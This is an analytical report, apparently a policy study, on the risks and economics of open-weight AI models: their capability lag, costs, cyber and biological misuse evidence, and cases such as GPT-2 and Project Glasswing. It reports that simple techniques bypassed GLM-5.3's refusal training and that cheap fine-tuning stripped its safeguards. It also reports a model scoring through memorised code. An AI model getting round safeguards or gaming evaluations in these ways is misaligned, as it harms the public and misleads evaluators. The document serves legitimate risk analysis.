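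A separate study by Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found that open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus measures a model by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can complete, and that time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

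Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability fall in much the same range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to eight months, based on outside data. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reported that in October the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, with open models a few months behind. Raschka's figure of 93 days for December is the shortest estimate. These estimates come from different tests, so the differences between them don't establish a trend.

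### What the same work costs

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use, but the savings vary widely. AISI compared the models on the price of one run on the simulated network, limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and on the price of the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Open-weight model closest to it on the short tasks | Network run: closed | Network run: open-weight | Short task: closed | Short task: open-weight |
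|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | about $85 | $46 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

V4-Pro had the cheapest run but did not get as far into the network as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. But if the model always gets stuck at the same step, 71 runs are no better than one, and on a real network most of them would give the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

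Spending more on tokens can also make up for part of the lag. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the recent doubling time, models take about ten months to improve that much. If open-weight models gain as much from longer runs, an attacker who spent five times as much on an open-weight model could do what others do with the newest closed one.

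These prices are relevant to the relative cost of turning a capability into attack or protection, a quantity Commey lists as unmeasured. However, they cover only computing. A defender's main costs are the staff who test and install patches, and AISI's tests don't include that work.

### Why the lag is not a substitution rate

AISI's lag could be used to set the substitution rates in Commey's welfare model if it were the average wait. An average of four to seven months would give a rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, well above his baseline of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders.

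But the same lag means different things for different groups. A state agency with the necessary chips will have a substitute by the time a comparable open-weight model is released, and perhaps sooner, because it can steal a model or copy a hosted one. Many defenders will get a substitute when the open-weight model is released at the earliest. A hospital still has to find hardware and staff, and it may not be allowed to use the model at all. American civilian agencies can no longer use DeepSeek, so a new DeepSeek model gives them no substitute, however good it is.

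AISI's estimate of the lag also covers only closed models that an open-weight model has already matched, because it pairs each open-weight model with an older closed model that performs about as well. In July, Mythos Preview had gone three months without an open-weight equal, so the estimate left it out. Leaving out such models can make the estimated lag too short.

Whether a model is an adequate substitute also depends on the task. Commey points out that a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out a whole intrusion. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the network, so attackers who need help only with short tasks would get a substitute well before those who need to carry out a whole intrusion.

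Finally, the tests compare models' full abilities. For the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that apply to public use of the American models, which an opportunistic misuser can't do. If a hosted service refuses to help with an attack, the best model available to that person may be an open-weight one, whatever its rank in the tests.

Mythos Preview provides a more direct observation. Anthropic restricted it to selected defenders in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to it on one test of hacking, so anyone with enough hardware had a partial substitute after about four months. If waiting times follow the exponential distribution that Commey assumes, this single wait is consistent with an average anywhere from about one month to 13 years. Researchers would need the same dates for many withheld models, separately for each task and group, to estimate the rate with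 any confidence.

### Downloading a model and running it

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a model that anyone can download but many cannot afford to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost about $243 an hour, or $5,800 a day, at a recent rental price of $3.79 an hour for one Nvidia H200. A government agency or a large bank could afford that, but most volunteers who maintain open-source software and most casual misusers could not.

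Smaller models need less hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that GLM-5.3 needs eight H200s, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. The article concludes that cost may be the biggest obstacle for malicious users.

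That estimate is probably far too high for most purposes. AISI's price for a run of the same length with GLM-5.2, the previous version, was $46, about 1/180 of that estimate. Tom's Hardware assumes that the eight processors handle one request at a time and that the model writes every token. But a hosting company serves many customers at once on the same machines, and most tokens in a long run are text that the model rereads, which costs much less than writing.

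An attacker can buy access from a hosting company for tens of dollars, but the company can see the requests and close the account. Renting or owning the machines avoids this but costs thousands. The hardware barrier therefore mainly protects against people who need privacy and have little money, and it weakens as smaller models improve.

Commey's model represents hardware as a delay between the publication of the weights and their effective use, and this delay can differ between adversaries and defenders. Moonshot's recommendation roughly indicates who has to wait, but not for how long. A company might rent processors in a day and then spend six months on approvals.

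### What GLM-5.3 can do for an attacker

On September 29, Anthropic published the most detailed public test of how an open-weight model could help attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits largely without human help and that it significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious users. They add that the same capabilities can benefit defenders.

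The closest comparison for GLM-5.3 is Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 4 or 5 points, so the result can't rank the two models. The attempts also cover only 41 flaws, which adds to the uncertainty. On a harder internal test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 failed every task.

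Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session GLM-5.3 worked for about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several new flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws that were already public into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time, eight hours of computing and $20.40.

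These tests compare models with each other, whereas an experiment on attackers would give some people GLM-5.3 and others older tools and count how many succeed. The people in Anthropic's sessions were professional security researchers, who knew what to ask for and could tell a promising result from a useless one. The results are therefore good evidence that the model saves skilled attackers time, or in Commey's terms, that it is useful to sophisticated adversaries. They are much weaker evidence of how many unskilled people could now carry out an attack. Yet when Commey varied his assumptions, the cost of opportunistic misuse affected the best policy more than the adversaries' substitution rate did.

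In an independent test, the security company Irregular tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Irregular examined successful runs from that test and found that code recalled from memory had contributed to about 80% of them. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without any skill at finding flaws, so scores on well-known software may overstate what a model would do on a company's private code. Memory can't fully explain the new browser flaws, because nobody had published them, though familiarity with the browser's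 code may have helped.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware suggests that the report may reflect this rivalry, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The findings on capability are still credible because they broadly match CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier. Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox agree with both.

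Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. He argued that this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of reported attacks is evidence against an immediate surge of amateur attacks, which people would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, because they can run the model on their own machines, where no provider keeps a record, and investigators can rarely tell which model helped to write an exploit.

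### What a model adds for a beginner

The question about beginners is most pressing for biological weapons, because a lack of laboratory skill may stop many people who want to make them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the most that a malicious user could get out of the model. Zhang reports that it did about as well on practical laboratory knowledge as OpenAI's best closed model and two Chinese open-weight models.

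If a new model scores the same as existing open-weight models, that is evidence that releasing it adds little risk, because anyone could already download the others. The same inference doesn't hold for a closed model, whose provider can screen biological questions in a way that is impossible once a model has been downloaded. The test helps estimate two terms in Commey's model, how useful the AI model is to each group and whether an adequate substitute already exists. It can't establish whether a higher score on written questions leads to more success in the laboratory.

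A controlled trial can estimate how much an AI model helps a beginner. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either the model or web search alone, then count how many in each group complete the same harmless laboratory tasks. The difference between the groups is an estimate of the help the model adds, which is its usefulness to opportunistic misusers in Commey's formula.

The size of a trial affects how much reassurance it can give. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a whole sequence of tasks with web search, and that a model doubles this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model instead raises success on one easier step from 40% to 60%, about 95 in each group would be enough. Completing the whole sequence matters most, and a trial with 75 people in each group could easily miss a doubling in that rate,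 so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule one out.

If a trial takes a year from design to publication, newer open-weight models may already be more capable than the ones it tested, so its results can understate the danger. They can also overstate it, because participants work legally in an equipped laboratory, while a real attacker has to obtain materials and avoid attention.

The companies' own conclusions have become more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AISI found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates on some open-ended tasks in biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, Anthropic has since said that its tests of Fable 5, a closed model, found "significant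 uplift" for a would-be maker of biological weapons, including capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else.

"Significant uplift" is a company's judgment, not an effect size. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests to Fable 5, but if open-weight models trail in biology by the same four to eight months as in general ability, a model that helps as much would be available without those filters in less than a year. The lag varies between skills, so this could happen sooner or much later. Only direct tests of open-weight models in biology could narrow the range.

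### How long safeguards last

Z.ai tried to limit misuse of GLM-5.3. Journalists Baptista and Chen report that it gave the model to selected partners first and delayed publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Only the refusal training is included in the weights that people download.

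Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the safety training between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Anthropic also altered a copy, which then refused about 2% to 6% of harmful requests on tests described in press accounts, down from more than 90%. Its general scientific ability was broadly unchanged. Similarly, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop UK AISI and CAISI from testing its ability to build exploits, and AISI met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

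Altering GLM-5.3-Flash cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing. That amount is an obstacle for a casual misuser, but only one person has to pay it, because others can download the altered copy.

Commey holds deterrence constant at 62%, and an extension of his formula shows how much it matters if deterrence fades instead. Let θ (theta) be the yearly rate at which it decays, and ρ the discount rate of 0.35. Then the constant level that would have the same effect on welfare is:

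equivalent deterrence = 0.62 × ρ / (ρ + θ)

| Time for deterrence to fall by half | Equivalent constant deterrence |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 21% |
| 4 years | 41% |
| Never | 62% |

Safeguarded weights need an equivalent figure of 14% to do better than minimally restricted ones, which they reach if deterrence takes at least seven months to fall by half. They need 42% to do better than controlled access, and for that deterrence would have to take more than four years to fall by half, longer than most models stay useful. If safeguards fade within a year, the case for publishing weights instead of keeping control of them has to depend on other factors, such as larger benefits or less misuse to deter.

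Deterrence may not fade as quickly as the first altered copies appear, because someone who wants to misuse a model still has to know that such copies exist, choose one that works and find somewhere to run it. A model the size of GLM-5.3 is difficult to run without a hosting company, and a company could decline to offer altered versions. Hardware requirements may therefore deter more casual misuse of the largest models than safeguards do.

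Filtering the training data is the main attempt to build a lasting safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report a tenfold advantage over defenses added later, but this measures the effort an attacker needs rather than how long the protection lasts. If removing a safeguard cost $4,400 before, a tenfold increase would make it $44,000. Many criminal groups could pay that, and if one published the result, no one else would have to pay.

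Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful is specialized, and a model without it can still be useful to nearly everyone. Hacking ability, however, builds on ordinary programming. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 relied on open-source code it had memorized, and a developer who filtered out that code would also lose much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Filtering may thus raise deterrence for biological misuse but not for cyberattacks, and a single deterrence figure for a whole model would hide the difference.

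Most studies of safeguards measure how much work it takes to defeat them, but the welfare calculation depends on how many people they deter from misusing a model. Researchers could estimate that number better by following a release over time and recording when the first working altered copy appears, how many people download it, and whether hosting companies offer it. The download counts would still include security researchers who use altered copies for legitimate work.

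## Observed use of open models and their effect on prices

In Commey's model, the benefits of publishing weights are assumed numbers. Data on which models people use and what they pay can test some of these assumptions. Most of the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and AI Gateway, run by the web hosting company Vercel. Both services pass developers' requests on to many different models.

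### A large share of use and a small share of revenue

Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models' share of AI use at about a third. Their 4% share of revenue is an older figure from May to September 2025, when they handled only about a fifth of use, according to Shrivastava (2026) in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, calculated similar shares from OpenRouter data, which cover just under 1% of the market. In those data, closed models had 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue, and their average price was six times that of open models.

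The small revenue share follows from the price gap. If a fifth of the tokens cost 1 each and the rest cost 6 each, the cheaper fifth brings in 0.2 / (0.2 + 4.8), or 4%, of the revenue. Open models can therefore be valuable to their users despite their low share of revenue, but that low share means a developer can rarely recover its training costs from this market alone.

Open models have since grown quickly on AI Gateway. The June and July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (both 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* report Vercel's figures for August and September. The last column is calculated from the other two.

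| Month of 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average open-weight price, relative to closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 1/10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 1/6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 1/8 |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | about 1/8 |

In December 2025 the open-weight share of tokens was only 7%. But Vercel's June and July data count as open-weight only the tokens that four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) served themselves. A customer who buys hosted access from DeepSeek isn't using the published weights, and could have bought the same service if DeepSeek had kept them private. The growth is therefore mainly evidence of demand for cheap Chinese models. Publishing the weights may still matter indirectly by limiting what DeepSeek can charge.

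Neither service represents the whole market. Both attract developers who like to compare models. Their data leave out subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT, which would raise the closed share, and models that people run on their own machines, which would raise the open share.

Counting tokens also favors models that do long tasks. Shrivastava reports that American closed providers still lead on OpenRouter by number of requests, with Google alone at 28.7%. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5–11, 2026, and American models 18.97 trillion. It does not account for the other 66 trillion.

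Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, estimates that the closed models of four leading American developers fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though the closed models' own weekly volume grew almost fortyfold. Much of the use of open models therefore seems to be work that nobody would have paid closed-model prices for.

### Did open models bring prices down?

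Prices fell steeply over the same years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a 600-fold decline, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Both are closed models, so the figure doesn't by itself show that openness lowered prices. Du also finds that the decline sped up around May 2024, when DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for $0.14. But OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month at a sixth of GPT-4's price, and a statistical test on 60 prices can date a change without identifying its cause. Mozilla attributes a 50-fold fall in three years largely to open models, a claim with the same weakness.

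The average price paid on AI Gateway fell 13.6% in July 2026. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed flat if customers had kept the same mix of models as in June, so the whole decline came from customers moving to cheaper models. Some of the cheaper models were closed, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano.

Competition from open models has had little visible effect at the top of the market. In one month, Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other developers, and it still collected 65% of spending. OpenAI did cut the price of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% from July 30, two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Tunguz, 2026, *There's not enough AI*). It left the price of its stronger GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. The timing is consistent with a response to Moonshot but doesn't prove it. Alderson's argument that open weights keep the leading labs from raising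 prices therefore has some support for routine work and much less for the hardest tasks.

A better test, which none of these studies ran, would track the prices of closed models before and after an adequate open substitute appears, and compare them with the prices of closed models that have no such substitute.

### Price gaps per task and savings from switching

A low price per token can also exaggerate the saving, because some models use more tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured the cost of its full set of tests, which Taboga reports:

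| Model | Access | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on it cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest of the five models. xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest to test, so low prices are not unique to open-weight models.

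Companies that have switched report savings, though the public evidence is thin. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times article. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and adapts open models with its own data. It reports that the adapted models do its tasks at least as well as closed models.

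Taboga gives average 2025 prices on OpenRouter of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones (an eightfold gap, though he describes it as sixfold). If AT&T saved the difference on 18 billion tokens a day, it would save roughly $11 million a year. However, a company of that size may pay less than the average price, and this estimate leaves out the cost of the engineers who adapt and maintain the models. Companies that tried open models and went back to closed ones are less likely to appear in the news.

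The cost of that extra work seems to stop many projects. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Shrivastava reports that AI projects, open or closed, reached production 67% of the time with an established vendor's help and 33% of the time when companies built everything themselves.

Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which users paid for a closed model although a cheaper open one scored higher on benchmarks. They estimated that switching would have saved these users $104–146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Scaled up to the whole market, the estimated saving was $20.1–48.3 billion, and their preferred figure was $24.8 billion.

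The $24.8 billion estimate covers users who didn't switch to open models, so it doesn't measure what openness has already achieved. Some of these users may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability or support, which benchmarks don't measure. Nagle and Yue can't separate these reasons from habit or ignorance. Most of the $24.8 billion is money that closed providers now collect and users would keep if they switched. A welfare calculation that includes both providers and users would count as gains only any saving in running costs and the value of the extra use that lower prices encourage.

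### How investors reacted to two releases

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices around two Chinese releases. For each, he measured the change in closing prices over a short window:

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 20, 2025 | July 16, 2026 |
| Window | January 24–27 | July 15–17 |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
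| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about costs. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it very cheaply, which suggested that the industry would need fewer chips, and chip companies' shares fell most. Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to use as leading closed models, so its release was news that the market had another capable supplier. This time the shares that fell most were those of Chinese companies that sell similar models and little else. The share price of Alibaba, which also publishes models but has a cloud business and other products, hardly moved.

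The method can't isolate the effect of either release. Taboga took the windows from market commentary, so he chose days when prices were already known to have moved, and the R1 window covers a single trading day. He didn't adjust for other news, which in July 2026 included a broader fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Both models were Chinese and open-weight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of openness from that of new Chinese competition. When Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot had promised to publish the weights but had not yet done so.

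Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, comes closer to isolating the effect of openness because he compared 23 open releases with 24 closed ones. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term yields on US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones. He found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models. But yields could rise because investors expect faster growth, more borrowing or even a greater chance of catastrophe, so the result can't be counted as a benefit.

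### Why closed providers kept customers at higher prices

Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. A closed provider also supplies software that lets the model use tools, enough computing power to answer quickly, and a contract that makes someone responsible for failures. Customers have also often built their own systems around one provider. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

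Data from AI Gateway suggest that the effort of switching models is only part of the reason. Changing models there takes one line of code, though customers may still have to retest their products. Yet Anthropic took more than 80% of spending on coding agents in July. This is probably because closed models do such work better, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. On a demanding test of it, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, likewise found that customers use closed models for more valuable tasks and that price is only weakly related to use.

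### Use in science and the spread of Chinese models

Unlike most companies, scientists have reason to preserve a model so that they can repeat an experiment on it years later, and open weights let them do so. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models for research. Papers that used only one family of models best show what researchers prefer, and in 2026, 44% of these used an open-weight family. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22%, while Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

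Dunivin then compared 48,129 of these papers by where their authors worked, adjusting for date and field. In 2026 the probability of using a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% for papers with a Chinese affiliation and 9.2% for those with no link to China. For other open-weight models, it was 15.0% and 18.5%. Openness itself doesn't explain the Chinese researchers' choices, because they didn't also prefer Llama. Quality, price, language and access could all explain them, but Dunivin can't separate these factors. Most of the 2026 papers that used Qwen lacked the data on authors' countries needed for this comparison.

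Researchers who chose Qwen for its price still gain permanent access to the version they use. Dunivin's data measure how many researchers could benefit from this access, but not how many use it.

Jin and colleagues provide the main evidence that American export controls helped Chinese open models to spread. They compared how often Chinese and American developers copied software projects in the five weeks before and after each of four policy events from August 2022 to December 2024. They inferred a developer's country from the hour of the activity. But GitHub, which hosts the projects, records times in UTC, so their "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the American morning. The last period also includes DeepSeek's release of V3 in late December 2024, which could have increased copying even without new controls.

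The spread of Chinese open models is clearer than its cause. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that they overtook American ones in total downloads in July 2025 and had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Jin and colleagues found that American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss them in papers. Companies may be using these models without disclosing it.

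### Benefits that have no price

Market data leave out much of what the welfare models count as benefits. In Mozilla's survey, 28% of developers who chose open models gave privacy as their main reason, and 30% gave cost. Infostart reports that Digital Realty, a data center operator, built an internal chat service on open-weight models and never sends customer data to outside closed models. Such a company pays for computers and staff, but market data don't include the value of the privacy it gains.

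Researchers could estimate the minimum value that companies place on privacy and control from the extra they pay to run models themselves. For example, if a hosting service charges $0.23 per million tokens for a model and a bank spends $0.60 to run the same model itself, the bank must value privacy and control at $0.37 or more per million tokens. Collecting such figures would require access to companies' internal accounts.

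The value of uninterrupted access is just as hard to estimate. Claude Fable 5 had reached 22 requests for every 100 to Opus 4.8 within four days, Vercel reports, before a US government order took it offline in June. When it returned in July, its daily volume recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. The interruption may have driven many early users away, although four days is too short to show who would have stayed. Nagle and Yue think that what outsiders learn from published models and build on them could be worth more than the savings, but their estimate leaves this out too.

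### Do laggards open and leaders stay closed?

The record mostly fits what the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues predicts. Anthropic earns the most on AI Gateway and keeps its weights private, while the companies behind the growth in open-weight use trail it. Leaders do publish weaker models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but these give away little of their lead. Meta fits less well because it kept Muse Spark closed even though it wasn't leading the field.

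Kimi K3 is harder to explain. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its release, and Moonshot charged accordingly but still promised to publish the weights. Moonshot's shortage of chips may be the reason, since it gives a company the same reason to publish as it gives a state. Most of the companies that are behind and publish their models are also Chinese, so the data can't separate the effect of being behind from the effects of scarce chips and government support.

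The next releases could help separate them. DeepSeek raised the prices of its flagship models in mid-August and still led OpenRouter's ranking in October, according to Global Times. If hosted access becomes more profitable for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the models of developers' choices predict that the two companies will start to withhold their best weights.

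## Three cases: GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face intrusion

If DeepSeek or Moonshot started to withhold its best weights, it would be doing what OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. That case and two from 2026 show what happened after developers delayed a release, gave a model to defenders first, or kept a model entirely to themselves.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, and published only its smallest version. The company worried that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages that impersonated others. It published larger versions in May and August and the largest on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI watched for misuse and had universities test how convincing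 the text was. It also hoped to start a discussion among AI researchers about when to publish.

Many researchers objected. Some thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and others complained that academics could not study a model they did not have. Several predicted that someone would soon build a copy, and on August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size that performed about as well. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. They argued that withholding the original achieved little because it was so easy to copy, and that researchers needed such models to build detectors of machine-written text.

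OpenAI therefore controlled the full capability for at most 189 days, and it published its own version 75 days after the copy appeared. A well-funded propaganda agency could have built a copy sooner, while a casual misuser had to wait for someone else to build one.

In November 2019 OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, although one group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. It also released a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, demonstrated the danger by using an adapted GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a state's Medicaid plan. He posted them on a federal website in October 2019, where they made up more than half of all the comments, then withdrew them and described the experiment.

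No large disinformation campaign using GPT-2 became publicly known in the following years. The delay can't explain this, because the full model has been freely available since November 2019. The danger was probably smaller than OpenAI feared, or people misused the model without anyone noticing.

OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as unusually cautious for such a weak model. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, accused the company of rewriting history. He thought the new account favored releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. His objection has some force, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. If OpenAI had seen a 5% chance of a harm 100 times as large as the loss from waiting, a delay that could reveal or prevent that harm would have been worthwhile. It is less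 certain that a few months of watching could have revealed it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Mythos Preview. Its tests showed that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable one.

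Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make the model itself generally available.

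The best-known result came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. According to an update of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder or with better methods the second time, but the difference is so large that the better model probably explains much of it. Nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

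Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers by May 22. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

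Even if all 75 repairs had taken place in the 45 days after April 7, fixing the 530 at that pace would take more than ten months. The pace may have risen since then, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some repairs. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But if that average covers only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, it leaves out the slowest cases.

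### How access widened, and the 168-day window

| Date in 2026 | Days since April 7 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, with about 50 partners |
| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public |
| June 12 | 66 | A US government order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
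| July 1 | 85 | Fable 5 returns |
| August | 116–146 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 |
| September 1 | 147 | Fable 5.1 goes to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners only |
| September 22 | 168 | The window computed in *The Oracle's Gambit* would end |
| October 6 | 182 | Anthropic offers security professionals three levels of access |

The organizations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Repairs by a few hundred organizations can therefore protect very many users. But Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the 200 or so partners would be 0.1% of them.

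In the same announcement, Anthropic said that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 one week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked hacking and sensitive biological questions. The government issued its order three days after the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it understands that officials believed they knew a way around the safeguards. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

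*The Oracle's Gambit* presents Glasswing as a real example of a pre-release. It computes a 24-week (168-day) window that ends when attackers get the full model. Anthropic never gave them that access. It released a restricted version after 63 days and continued to limit the versions with fewer safeguards to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirms that this division continued with the September models.

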